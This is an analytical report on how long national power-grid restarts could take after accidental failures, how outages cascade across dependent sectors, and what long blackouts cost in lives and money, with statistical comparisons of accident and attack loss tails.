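Conditions were favourable because the equipment was mostly undamaged, the weather was mild, the blackout started in daylight, and France had power to spare. Even so, restart attempts failed in six parts of Spain and twice in Portugal. The expert panel has since recommended realistic black-start tests every three years and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network.

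### Venezuela, March 2019

Venezuela's restart went much worse. On 7 March 2019 the country lost power from the Guri dam, which produced most of its electricity. Independent engineers mostly blamed a brush fire under the high-voltage lines. The government blamed an American cyberattack but gave the public no good evidence of one.

Operators tried several times to rebuild the grid from Guri, but it kept collapsing. On 9 March it failed again after the government said about 70% of supply had returned. Transformers also exploded at a substation near the dam. Most areas had power again by about 14 March, but another national blackout followed on 25 March.

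The usual explanation is that many gas and oil plants near the cities had decayed and no longer worked, and that skilled staff had left the country. Operators therefore had to send power from Guri over hundreds of kilometres of lightly loaded line, which is hard for the reasons above, with few generators at the far end to steady the voltage. Nobody has published a full independent investigation, so it is unclear how much each problem contributed.

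If the fire explanation is right, an ordinary accident left a country of nearly 30 million people with little or no reliable power for a week. That was several times longer than Spain's outage, and the main difference was the condition of the grid before the accident.

### The near miss in Texas, February 2021

Texas came close to needing a full black start on the night of 14 to 15 February 2021, when severe cold and a gas shortage shut down generators faster than operators could cut demand. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, according to The Zweig List. After nine minutes below that level, protective relays would have started disconnecting more generators. ERCOT later told its board that the grid had been four minutes and 37 seconds from that point, as ABC13's *Texas power grid was 4 minutes from catastrophic failure* reports.

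Operators stopped the fall by ordering utilities to cut customers off, but the shortage lasted for days. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation, nearly half of Texas's record winter demand, was out of action for over two consecutive days. Operators deliberately cut off 23,418 MW of demand in Texas and neighbouring regions, the largest such cut in American history.

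Restarting the Texas grid might have been very difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that nine of the state's 13 main black-start generators, and six of the 15 backups, had trouble at some point during the emergency, some because of the cold and some because they lacked fuel. Texas also has only small connections to its neighbours, so it could not have relied on the kind of help Spain received. ERCOT officials said at the time that a full collapse could have left the state without power for weeks or months.

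Nobody can check that estimate, and grid officials had a reason to emphasize how bad the alternative would have been, because they were defending an order to cut off millions of people. Still, the cold that caused the shortage also disabled many of the generators meant for the restart. A software fault could have a similar effect if it was in a controller that both ordinary and black-start plants use. Fixing a controller would probably be quicker than thawing a gas field, if engineers knew where the fault was.

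### How fast Great Britain plans to restart

Great Britain's grid operator, the National Energy System Operator (NESO), is legally required to be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours and all demand nationwide within five days. NESO's *Electricity System Restoration Standard* sets out this duty, and the arrangements must be in place by 31 December 2026.

That date still stands, but some of the supporting work is running late. GC0186, a related change to the technical rules, will not reach the energy regulator Ofgem for a decision until late spring 2027, according to a NESO consultation. The working group described having it in place by the deadline as ideal but not critical. In its *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, NESO asks the companies that own the transmission lines whether they are confident of starting at least two local restoration plans in each region within two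 and a half hours. The speed of the rest of the restoration depends on how quickly these first islands are running.

The standard requires NESO to be able to restart the grid in five days, which doesn't mean that a real restart would take only that long. NESO can show it has this ability only through models, contracts, drills and tests of single plants, because a full test would mean blacking out the country. In Spain, several black-start attempts failed on a day when little else was wrong, which suggests some caution about such evidence.

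### What could turn days into weeks

Failed attempts alone are unlikely to delay a restart for weeks. If each attempt takes eight hours and independently succeeds with probability p, the average time to success is 8/p hours, which is 16 hours if p is one half and 80 hours if p is one tenth. Three weeks allows 63 attempts, and even if p is one tenth, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.1% (0.9⁶³). A restart would take that long only if something kept p very low or prevented operators from trying at all, and at least five things could do so.

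**Drained batteries.** Substations have batteries that power their relays, breakers and communications when the grid is dead. These often last between several hours and a day, and mobile phone mast batteries may run out sooner. Once a substation's batteries run down, operators can no longer control it remotely, and a crew has to bring a generator. Any accident that causes a long enough blackout will drain the batteries, even without a second fault. This is likely to delay the restart by days, or longer if there are far too few generators and crews.

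**Lost communications.** Operators have to coordinate hundreds of switching steps with people in power stations and local control rooms. The voice failures in Spain slowed this work but did not stop it, because the national operators kept their own network. An accident could plausibly disable both the phone companies' networks and the operators' own. In 2022, engineers at Rogers lost their phone service and their means of repairing it at the same time. A similar fault during a blackout would leave grid crews with only satellite phones, radios and messengers. This would probably add days too, since a phone company with electricity can usually repair a software fault much faster than that. But the company may need power from the grid to make the repair, and the grid operator needs phones to restore that power.

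Restarting a grid can take longer if the fuel supply depends on electricity. Some gas pipelines use electric compressors, and filling stations need power to pump diesel for backup generators. In Texas, utilities trying to save the grid accidentally cut off electricity to some gas wells and processing plants, because many gas companies had not registered their sites as critical. This further reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Something similar could happen after a software failure. A country with plenty of water behind its dams, or oil stored at its black-start plants, is much less exposed.

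Distrust of control software could slow a restart, because operators may not want to re-energise a line if its monitoring software or protective relays might have caused the blackout. In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers ruined some of the communications equipment, and the control centres were still not fully back to normal months after the power returned. A bad update to a common type of relay could create the same distrust by accident, though engineers could usually reinstall the earlier version without an intruder undoing their work.

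Operators may not know at first that the failure was an accident. Linnert and colleagues recount that the day after the Iberian blackout, a Spanish court opened an investigation into whether a cyberattack had caused it, although Red Eléctrica had ruled one out. The restart went ahead anyway, but operators might have been more hesitant if the software had behaved strangely. An AI tool would make restarting the grid harder if staff relied on it to plan switching and could not tell why it had given a bad order. If the tool ran in a distant data centre, they might also lose access to it as soon as communications failed.

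**Damaged large transformers.** These machines can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order. The wait for a new one has grown a great deal:

- Waits averaged about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024, according to estimates by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft by the council that advises the American president on infrastructure.
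- In the second quarter of 2025 the wait was 128 weeks for power transformers, and 144 for the units that connect power stations to the grid, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*.
- The wait for the power-station units had passed 160 weeks by the first quarter of 2026, ColoradoBiz reports.
- In May 2026, ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* (2026) quoted analysts at PwC who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years.

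These are waiting times for ordinary commercial orders, so they overstate how long a blackout would last. In an emergency, utilities could install spares, move transformers from less important sites, route power around the damage or take over another customer's order. They might supply a city only partly, with rotating cuts, for months. A blackout of many weeks would require losing more transformers than the spares could replace, at sites the grid needs to operate.

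Accidents do destroy individual transformers. A fire at a London substation in March 2025 closed Heathrow Airport for most of a day. NESO's investigation found that moisture had probably entered a component, and that a 2018 test had shown signs of this. The rest of the British grid kept running. Losing dozens of transformers at once by accident is much less plausible, because relays protect them and different companies own and configure the equipment. It would probably take a bad relay update at many sites, followed by short circuits there before anyone noticed the error.

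Once a blackout has lasted long enough, the first three obstacles arise without any further fault, and they make one another worse. They are therefore a stronger reason to worry about accidents than the transformers are. If operators do not have stable islands within about a day, they may have to continue with dead batteries, poor communications and falling fuel stocks. The best available example of a badly weakened grid is Venezuela's, which took a week to restore, well short of three weeks.

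### What the extra time would cost

Consider a system with a demand of 25 gigawatts, about the size of Spain's on the day of the blackout. If operators restore it at a steady rate over T hours, on average half of the demand is missing during that time, so the energy that customers do not receive is

E = ½ × 25 × T gigawatt-hours

We can put a dollar value on this by assuming that each undelivered megawatt-hour costs society $10,000. The figure is only illustrative, because estimates differ enormously between countries, customers and times of day.

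| Time to full restoration | Energy not supplied | Cost at 10,000 dollars per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 200 gigawatt-hours | 2 billion dollars |
| 5 days | 1,500 gigawatt-hours | 15 billion dollars |
| 3 weeks | 6,300 gigawatt-hours | 63 billion dollars |

The first row is roughly right for Spain. Drawing straight lines between the reported shares of demand gives about 250 gigawatt-hours, because restoration started slowly. Spain's main business federation estimated the loss at about 1.6 billion euros.

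The costs in all three rows exceed the 1 billion dollars that marks a serious disaster, but none reaches the 100 billion dollars that marks a national catastrophe. At this price, a steady restoration would have to take about 33 days for the cost to reach 100 billion dollars. At 16,000 dollars per megawatt-hour, three weeks would be enough.

The amount of undelivered energy also depends on how much power returns early. A system that met the British targets exactly, progressing steadily to 60% after one day and 100% after five, would leave about 900 gigawatt-hours undelivered. That is 40% less than the 1,500 in the table, although both restorations take five days.

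Real costs would not grow in proportion to the missing energy. Some damage comes early, as when an aluminium smelter loses power for a few hours and the molten metal solidifies in its cells, which can badly damage it. Many other early losses are partly recoverable, since a shop that closes on Monday may sell more on Wednesday. As the outage continues, fewer purchases can wait, and generator fuel, clean water, medicine and cash start to run out at different times, each of which can cause a sharp rise in costs.

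Other effects slow the growth. Operators try to reconnect hospitals, water works and telephone exchanges first, so the customers still waiting in the third week should, on average, need power less urgently. People also adapt by moving in with relatives, buying generators or shifting work elsewhere.

The size of the economy also limits the loss of production. Spain produces very roughly 100 billion dollars of goods and services in three weeks. If output fell in proportion to the missing electricity, a steady three-week restoration would cost about 50 billion, somewhat less than the table's figure. Losses in a country of that size would reach 100 billion only if nearly all work stopped for the whole three weeks, or if the blackout ruined a lot of equipment or killed many people. In the United States, 100 billion dollars is little more than one day's output, but the mainland has three largely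 separate grids, so a single cascade would be unlikely to black out the whole country.

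## Can one fault stop many sectors at once?

One fault can stop many sectors at once, most easily by cutting off their electricity. Phones, card payments, fuel pumps and tap water all need power, and their backup batteries, tanks and stockpiles last from minutes to days. A fault in another shared component, such as software or a satellite time signal, can also disrupt several sectors directly. No accidental software fault has yet stopped most of a country's essential services for a week.

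### What stops, hour by hour

Few public studies follow a long blackout through every sector. *What happens during a blackout*, a 2011 report by Petermann, Bradke and colleagues for the German parliament's Office of Technology Assessment, does this for a hypothetical blackout of at least two weeks across several German states. Its timings come from expert reports, interviews with operators and records of past outages, not from a simulation, and they vary a lot by place and company.

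| Time since the power failed | What stops | What keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Electric trains, card terminals, cash machines, most petrol stations, internet routers | Battery radios, hospitals on generators, transfers between banks |
| 15 minutes to 8 hours | Local telephone exchanges, mobile masts, emergency-service radio, water pumps without generators | Water from raised tanks, at lower pressure |
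| 8 to 24 hours | Raised tanks as they run empty, most pharmacies and doctors' surgeries, generators on many farms | Waterworks on generators, larger bank branches |
| 2 to 7 days | Main telephone exchanges, most food warehouses, waterworks once their fuel runs out (about day 5) | Some hospitals, at a reduced level |
| Second week | Remaining bank branches, regional stock exchanges | Transfers between banks, the Frankfurt stock exchange |

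In a power cut, a telephone network works only as long as the part with the least backup power. The main exchanges had backup power for between eight hours and four days, but customers reach them through local exchanges and mobile masts, which had between 15 minutes and eight hours. Phone companies had put their best backup in the main exchanges, where it helps most in a small power cut but is nearly useless when a whole region loses power. In Global Issues' *UN leads call to prepare 'for when digital systems fail'* (2026), Kamal Kishore, head of the United Nations disaster risk office, gives a similar figure of nine hours for most masts. German emergency services were about to become more vulnerable, because the base stations of their new radio system had batteries for two hours, while the old ones had lasted four to eight.

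Petermann and colleagues expected banks to keep settling payments with one another for the whole two weeks, but they expected the public to be unable to use cards or cash machines from the first minute. In April 2025, millions of people in Spain and Portugal were in fact unable to pay by card or travel by train (Euronews, 2025).

Water service lasts longer than phone service in many places. Waterworks with generators can run at perhaps 30 to 60% of normal output. Germany also has about 5,200 emergency wells. A well that yields 6 cubic metres an hour for 15 hours a day can give 6,000 people 15 litres each per day, so together the wells could supply about 31 million people, more than a third of the population. People would have to live close enough to carry the water home, and 15 litres would leave little for flushing toilets.

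Hospitals have generators and stocks of medicine, so they keep working longer in a power cut than the rest of the health service. They then receive more patients from dialysis centres and nursing homes that have no power. In the German state of Baden-Württemberg, only about a third of old people's and nursing homes had emergency power. Petermann and colleagues expected medical care to collapse within a week unless help came from outside the region.

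They also thought it would be "almost impossible to prevent a collapse of society as a whole", though their own evidence is less bleak. After the 2003 blackout, phone companies in Ontario brought in generators from outside the province, and all mobile services were working normally by the fourth day. But some of the study's timings are now too optimistic. About half of German landlines in 2009 were analogue and drew the little power they needed from the exchange. Internet phones have since replaced most of them, and these stop working as soon as the router loses power.

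The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists a national power cut as unlikely but gives it the highest impact rating, "catastrophic", because it could set off a rapid "domino effect" in water, communications and transport. An earlier register entry, *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, reports that Great Britain has never had a nationwide blackout. The top rating can reflect deaths, financial losses or lost services, so it does not necessarily imply thousands of deaths.

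These are expert judgements, and measurements are scarce. A project report for NESO (2024) found that the government and the energy regulator had only qualitative scenarios for extreme shocks to Great Britain's energy system. *When digital systems fail* (2026), a report by the UN telecommunications agency (ITU) and two partners, does cite figures from research on storms and floods, in which knock-on failures caused up to 89% of the disruption and affected up to ten times as many people as the original hazard. Both figures are maximums, and storms also wreck equipment, which software faults seldom do.

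### Sectors that need each other to restart

Some sectors cannot restart without each other. The power grid and the phone network are the clearest example, and fuel deliveries depend on both. In 2009 the Swiss civil protection office rated such dependencies from 0 to 3, assuming a three-week national blackout. It rated the effect of losing power on telecommunications at 3 and the effect of losing telecommunications on power at 2.

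A loop like this does no harm while backup supplies last. If the phone network can run on batteries for b hours and the grid takes r hours to restart, grid crews keep their phones as long as r is less than b. Spain's restart took about 15½ hours, longer than most phone-mast batteries last, but its grid operators had their own separate network. The loop becomes dangerous when r is greater than b and nobody has a substitute for the phones, because losing them makes r longer still.

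People outside the affected area can break a loop at any point. A few generators from the next province will restart the phones, which makes everything else easier to restore. The size of the area without power therefore matters a great deal, perhaps more than the number of links between sectors. A region with working neighbours can import generators, fuel and crews, while a large island that has lost power everywhere has to find nearly everything itself.

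Some equipment also gets harder to restart the longer it stands idle. Sewage plants use bacteria to break down waste. Enough bacteria survive four or five days without power for a robust plant to restart without much difficulty. After a longer outage, staff have to grow new cultures, so the plant stays shut for some time after its electricity returns. Water companies may need to flush and disinfect their pipes before the water is safe to drink.

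Newer technology has added links that the German study could not cover. In one of ITU's scenarios, a heatwave overheats data centres, including one that hosts the system managing traffic on a mobile network. The system starts to slow the network down, and thousands of masts then lose their cooling. None of the early problems is bad enough to trigger an alert at the company affected, so no one sees the whole problem. The scenario is illustrative and its timings are invented, but the hidden dependency is realistic. Engineers lost their diagnostic tools in much the same way during the 2021 Facebook outage.

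### A model of sudden collapse

In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009, published in *Nature* in 2010), the physicist Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues gave a mathematical reason to worry about networks that depend on each other. Their model pairs each node in one network, such as a power station, with one node in another, such as a computer that controls it. A node works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network.

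The cascade runs as follows:

1. A random fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A fail.
2. Other nodes in A lose their connection to the largest cluster, and fail too.
3. The partners of all these nodes fail in B, which cuts off more nodes there.
4. The partners of those nodes fail in A, and the process repeats until nothing changes.

If the links within each network are random, with an average of k per node, the share P of nodes that survive satisfies

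P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

For a single network the equation is the same without the square. With k = 4, a single network's working cluster shrinks gradually as nodes are lost, reaching nothing when 75% are gone. The linked pair collapses at a loss of about 39%, where the working share drops abruptly from 31% of nodes to almost none. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a later overview, describes the same contrast between gradual failure in isolated networks and abrupt failure in linked ones.

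A single network with a few very well-connected hubs usually withstands random failures better than one in which all nodes have about the same number of links. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that when two such networks depend on each other, the hubs make them more fragile, because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected node in the other.

This is doubtful evidence about real infrastructure, because the model leaves out nearly everything that slows a real collapse. Its nodes have no batteries or second supplier, and nobody repairs them. It counts a small group of nodes cut off from the main cluster as failed, although a real town with its own power station can sometimes keep running on its own. The model also ignores the physical laws that govern electricity, which can make a real grid fail far from the original fault.

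Later work relaxed some of these assumptions and got different results. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a follow-up with the same title, covers networks in which only some nodes depend on the other network. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in the same year that if this share is small enough, the collapse is gradual instead of abrupt. In 2017, Mert Korkali and colleagues used a more detailed model of a power grid and its communications. In all but their most extreme case, closer links between the two made the grid safer, because operators could use the communications to stop a cascade. But Amir Bashan and colleagues found in 2013 that when nodes link only to others physically near them, even a small amount of mutual dependence can cause an abrupt collapse.

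The model's original real-world example is also disputable. Buldyrev and colleagues cited the September 2003 blackout across nearly all of Italy, in which they said power stations and communications servers disabled each other. The European grid operators' inquiry attributed the collapse to overloaded lines into Italy and to generators that disconnected too early. The model is good evidence that mutual dependence can make a collapse sudden, but its 39% figure is not a prediction about an actual grid.

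### One cause, five sectors

A shared fault can disrupt many sectors directly, without spreading from one to the next. The CrowdStrike update crashed computers in airlines, hospitals and banks even though the electricity stayed on and none of these sectors had brought down the others. Stockpiles and batteries help little against such a fault, because the sectors fail together and one may be the fallback for another.

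Without a shared cause, many sectors are very unlikely to fail at once. Suppose that power, phones, payments, water and transport each have a 1% chance per year of failing for a week. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five happen in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion, and even then they could happen in different months.

Now suppose that 5% of each sector's risk comes from one cause that stops all five. In general, if p is the yearly risk for each of n sectors and β is the share that comes from the common cause, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

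P(all fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The second is about 8 in 100 billion, so independent failures add almost nothing. A shared cause behind a twentieth of the risk makes the joint failure five million times as likely.

The result depends almost entirely on β, which nobody has measured for whole sectors. If β is 0.1%, the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year, and if β is 20%, it is 1 in 500. Nuclear engineers estimate β from records of duplicate pumps and valves that failed together, and often get a few percent. But those are near-identical parts in the same building, and a water company and a bank have much less in common. History doesn't help narrow the range either, because at 1 in 2,000 a year there would be a 99% chance of seeing no such event in 25 years.

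The calculation also assumes that the shared fault stops each sector completely for a week. Past software accidents disrupted only some firms in each sector, mostly for hours or a few days, while competitors carried on. If the 5% included milder faults, and only one shared fault in a hundred were severe enough to stop all five sectors for a week, the result would fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200,000.

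### What the sectors actually share

Electricity is the most widely shared component across sectors, and the only one whose loss is known to stop nearly all of them. Satellite timing may well be the second most widely shared. Banks, phone networks and parts of the grid use precise time signals from navigation satellites to synchronize their clocks. In ITU's solar-storm scenario, these signals are lost, and payment systems reject transactions because they cannot establish their order.

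A small accident of this type has already happened. On 26 January 2016, as the US Air Force retired an old GPS satellite, a software error on the ground shifted the time signal by about 13 millionths of a second. Equipment alarms went off at telecommunications companies around the world for about 12 hours, and some digital radio broadcasts were disrupted, but most people noticed nothing. Many networks have their own clocks, which stay accurate enough for hours or days. Europe, Russia and China also run separate satellite systems, which compatible receivers can use.

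Companies in one industry can also share a supplier. In December 2018 an expired digital certificate in software from Ericsson, a Swedish maker of network equipment, cut off mobile data for about 32 million people on the British network O2 and its partners for most of a day. SoftBank's customers in Japan lost service at about the same time. The fault also affected public transport, because London's electronic bus-stop displays used O2. Customers of rival British networks were unaffected.

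Three American companies supply well over half of the world's cloud computing market. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls heavy dependence on a few providers "mass criticality", and applies the term even to ordinary programming toolkits that thousands of companies build into their products. A popular AI model could become another such component.

Still, a good deal of diversity remains. Even the CrowdStrike file reached under 1% of Windows devices. Water pumps, protective relays and hospital generators mostly run on specialised controllers from several manufacturers, and their owners update them rarely and at different times. The cloud providers divide their services into regions that are meant to fail separately. But different products often contain the same library or chip, and the buyer may not know it.

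The British government added a "digital resilience failure" to its National Risk Register in 2026, citing the outage of July 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a digital outage that would shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting. The magazine gives the official likelihood, which the government measures over five years, as anywhere from 1% to over 25%, and the impact as anywhere from moderate to catastrophic. The range is so wide that it may cover several scenarios, and it is little help in choosing a value for β.

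### Deaths in long blackouts

The August 2003 blackout in New York gives the cleanest estimate of how many people a blackout kills, because no storm struck at the same time. Anderson and Bell estimated about 90 extra deaths, 28% more than normal. Accidental deaths more than doubled, but most of the extra deaths were from illness. In a city of eight million, that is about 11 extra deaths per million people in roughly a day.

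It is harder to tell how many deaths the Texas blackouts of February 2021 caused. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, including about two thirds from exposure to cold and 19 from carbon monoxide, which people often inhale when they run generators or burn fuel indoors. BuzzFeed News compared total deaths with the usual number and estimated about 700 extra deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. Some of these people would have died even with the power on, for instance on icy roads, while others froze in homes that had lost their heating. No published estimate cleanly separates the two groups.

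Hurricane Maria, which struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, caused the longest blackout in modern American history. The government at first counted 64 deaths. A team at George Washington University later estimated 2,975 extra deaths by the end of February 2018. A Harvard-led team surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 extra deaths by the end of 2017, with a range of 793 to 8,498. The average household in that survey went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile coverage.

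Not all these deaths can be blamed on the blackout, since the hurricane also destroyed houses and blocked roads. The Harvard team's respondents attributed about a third of deaths to delayed or interrupted medical care. That third would include both patients whose ventilators lost power and patients cut off by a washed-out bridge, so even that figure does not isolate the effect of lost power. The George Washington estimate works out to around 6 deaths per million people per day, based on the island's population of 3.3 million and a period of about 160 days during which power was slowly returning.

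These rates allow a rough guess about a larger blackout. At 6 to 11 deaths per million per day, a country of 50 million people with no power at all would lose about 2,000 to 4,000 people in a week and 6,000 to 12,000 in three. In a note to their passage on dialysis patients, Petermann and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of the same order, a five-digit number of victims in a blackout of several weeks.

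So an accidental blackout could kill enough people to reach the second tier (national catastrophe) after about a week, or about two weeks if operators restored power steadily. Economic losses would take much longer to reach that tier. On the figures used earlier for a Spain-sized grid, a steady restoration would have to take about 33 days to cost 100 billion dollars. The estimate of deaths could be too high for a mild spring and too low for a cold winter. The daily death rate may also change, falling once the frailest people have died or rising when water and medicine run out.

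Reaching the top tier would take a much larger failure. At New York's rate, a blackout of the entire world would have to last about 16 weeks to kill 10 million people, and no one has described a software accident that could cause that. Sixteen weeks may be too long an estimate, because such a blackout would presumably also cause hunger and disease, which the New York figure does not include. But even a two-week worldwide blackout is very hard to produce by accident, because the world's grids are not all connected.

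### The cost in money

The Texas freeze may have caused more than 100 billion dollars in losses without any software fault. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited estimates of 80 to 130 billion for the state, although the federal weather agency NOAA put the damage at about 24 billion. Even if the Texas grid operator had kept its largest cut, 20,000 MW, in place for 70 hours, the undelivered electricity would have cost about 14 billion dollars at 10,000 dollars per megawatt-hour. For the higher estimates to be right, burst pipes and other frost damage would have to account for much of the rest.

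The best-known scenario for a long blackout is *Business Blackout*, which the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge published in 2015. Malware damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, and 93 million people lose power, some for weeks. The blackout costs the American economy $243 billion over several years, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version, in which 100 generators are damaged. The $243 billion loss is well within the second tier, and the $1 trillion loss is still only about a tenth of the $10 trillion threshold for a global catastrophe.

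These numbers estimate the cost of a deliberate attack, though people sometimes cite them as the cost of a software failure. In the scenario, the attackers choose which generators to damage and strike when demand is high. No accident on record has destroyed machines on that scale. The cost estimate is still useful, because a broken generator takes as long to replace after an accident as after an attack. But the scenario does not estimate how likely an accident is to do such damage.

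An unintended event, such as an extreme solar storm, could perhaps be even more expensive. ITU cites a separate 2013 Lloyd's assessment that put the cost of such a storm at 0.6 to 2.6 trillion dollars in North America alone. A solar storm drives currents through power lines across a continent and can damage many transformers at once, whatever software their owners use. A software accident has no comparable way to reach hardware from so many makers.

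The German study's forecast is much vaguer. *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* (2010), a summary by the same team, puts the damage from a blackout of several weeks at "several magnitudes higher" than the several billion dollars that some past blackouts had cost. The English edition of the full report has only "far higher", which is easier to defend. Germany produced about 65 billion dollars of goods and services a week in 2010, so a complete two-week national standstill would have cost about 130 billion in lost output. That would just reach the second tier, and the study's blackout covers only several of the country's 16 states.

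## Do accidents or attacks have heavier tails?

Neither accidents nor attacks consistently have the heavier tail in the available data. In Europe, accidents cause far more lost phone and internet service than attacks do, but attacks cause nearly all the lost service at firms that issue electronic signatures. For financial losses, which has the heavier tail depends on the database. Attackers can look for the worst failure available, which makes very large losses more frequent but doesn't necessarily change the shape of the tail.

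### What a tail exponent measures

Losses have a heavy tail when very large ones are rare but still far more likely than under a bell curve. The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a power law. If m is the smallest loss it covers, the chance that a loss exceeds x is

P(loss > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

A smaller tail exponent a means a heavier tail. Losses above ten times a given size are 10^(−a) times as likely as losses above that size, or about 5% as likely if a is 1.3 and 4% if a is 1.4. For losses above a hundred times that size, the figures are 0.25% and 0.16%.

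The exponent also determines how much of the damage comes from a few events. If a is 1.3, the worst 1% of events cause about 35% of all losses in the long run. If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and the average of the recorded losses keeps growing as the record gets longer. This happens because sooner or later an event outweighs most of what came before.

Many papers instead report α, the exponent of the probability density. Adding up the density x^(−α) over all losses above x gives a total proportional to x^(−(α−1)), so a = α − 1. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) notes that some writers call α − 1 the "Pareto exponent". Mistaking α for a makes a tail look much lighter than it is. If α is 2.3, for example, the mistake would put the chance of a tenfold larger loss at 0.5% instead of 5%.

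### Blackouts and terrorist attacks

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) fitted power laws to 24 data sets, including the number of customers who lost power in American blackouts and the number of people killed in terrorist attacks worldwide. The density exponents were 2.3 for blackouts and 2.4 for attacks, so a is about 1.3 and 1.4 respectively. On these figures, blackouts have a slightly heavier tail.

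The gap of 0.1 is well within the margin of error, since the standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2 combine to √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36. The blackout estimate relies on only 59 events, because the power law fitted only blackouts affecting more than about 230,000 customers. Within one standard error, a for blackouts could range from 1.0 to 1.6, which would put the chance of a tenfold larger blackout between 10% and 2.5%.

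Estimates from other fitting methods differ by more than this. *Power Laws Associated with Self-Organized Criticality* (2025) lists four estimates for each subject. The density exponents range from 1.35 to 2.30 for blackouts and from 2.20 to 2.64 for terrorist attacks. Blackouts have the heavier tail in all four comparisons, but this agreement is weak evidence because the estimates reuse the same events. The highest and lowest blackout estimates differ by about three times their combined standard error, so the stated errors must leave out much of the uncertainty. *Self-Organized Criticality in Solar and Stellar Flares* (2019), which refits several of the same datasets, finds that the slope depends most on where the fitted range begins and ends.

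Blackouts may not follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues rated the support for one as only "moderate" for both blackouts and terrorist attacks, because a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually falls faster, fitted about as well. For blackouts, they also could not confidently rule out an exponential distribution, which has a light tail.

Choosing a power law over an exponential curve changes the estimates little within the range of the data, but enormously beyond it. Suppose a power law with a = 1.3 and an exponential curve give the same average size for blackouts above 230,000 customers. The chance that such a blackout exceeds 2.3 million customers is 5% under the power law and 7% under the exponential. For 23 million customers, the chance is 1 in 400 under the power law and about 1 in 8 trillion under the exponential. The largest blackout in the data affected 7.5 million customers,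 so the data cannot show which estimate for 23 million is closer.

Blackouts are measured in customers and terrorist attacks in deaths, and the harm from a blackout may grow faster than the number of customers affected, since large blackouts tend to last longer. If harm is proportional to x^b, where x is the number of customers, its tail exponent is a/b. If every customer suffers the same harm, b = 1 and the exponent is still a. With a = 1.3 and b = 1.2, the exponent for harm is 1.08, so a harm at least ten times larger is about 8% as likely, compared with 5% when b = 1. Nobody has measured b well enough to put blackouts and terrorist attacks on one scale.

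The two datasets also describe the wrong events for this question. Storms and equipment faults cause many American blackouts, with no software error involved, and most terrorists use bombs and guns. A fairer comparison would use one kind of loss, measured in one unit and sorted by cause.

### Data breaches sorted by cause

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, made this comparison for American data breaches that became public between 2005 and September 2015. They counted 1,412 negligent breaches, such as lost laptops and files posted online by mistake, and 781 malicious ones, such as hacking and theft by employees.

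Malicious breaches were typically larger, with a median of 3,141 records against 383 for negligent ones. The two groups differed much less in their share of very large breaches. By the paper's count, 121 negligent breaches (about 9%) and 93 malicious ones (about 12%) exposed at least 500,000 records. A log-normal distribution fitted the malicious breaches, while the negligent ones needed a version skewed further towards large sizes. Most negligent breaches therefore exposed few records, but a minority were about as large as the worst malicious ones.

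The number of records lost or stolen is a poor measure of harm, because a thief usually means to use what he steals, while a laptop left on a train may never reach anyone interested in its data. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) covers financial losses as well as records. It uses two commercial databases of company losses, Advisen and SAS, and the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list that Edwards and colleagues had used. The table gives the paper's preferred estimates of a, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

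| Database and measure | Malicious | Negligent |
|---|---|---|
| Advisen, money lost | 0.90 (0.63–1.17) | 0.64 (0.33–0.94) |
| SAS, money lost | 0.97 (0.64–1.29) | 1.15 (0.66–1.64) |
| Advisen, accounts affected | 0.82 (0.70–0.95) | 0.74 (0.35–1.14) |
| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, records | 0.43 (0.38–0.48) | 0.50 (0.46–0.54) |

Negligent incidents have the heavier tail in both Advisen rows, and malicious incidents have it in the other two, but the intervals overlap in every row. Each money estimate is based on 34 to 87 large losses. Both tails are very heavy in all the databases. At a = 0.90, a loss ten times larger is 13% as likely, and at a = 0.64 it is 23% as likely.

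Eling and colleagues also found that, when measured by the number of records or accounts, the tail for negligent incidents had grown heavier since 2016. They suggest that a mistake inside a company can expose everything in a system, whereas an attacker usually wants a particular set of data. They admit that the academic evidence for this explanation is weak.

These databases have a serious limitation for judging catastrophes, because each entry is a loss to one organisation. A faulty update that stops 10,000 companies would appear as many separate losses, if at all. The tables therefore show how much one company can lose, but give little information about how many can lose money at once.

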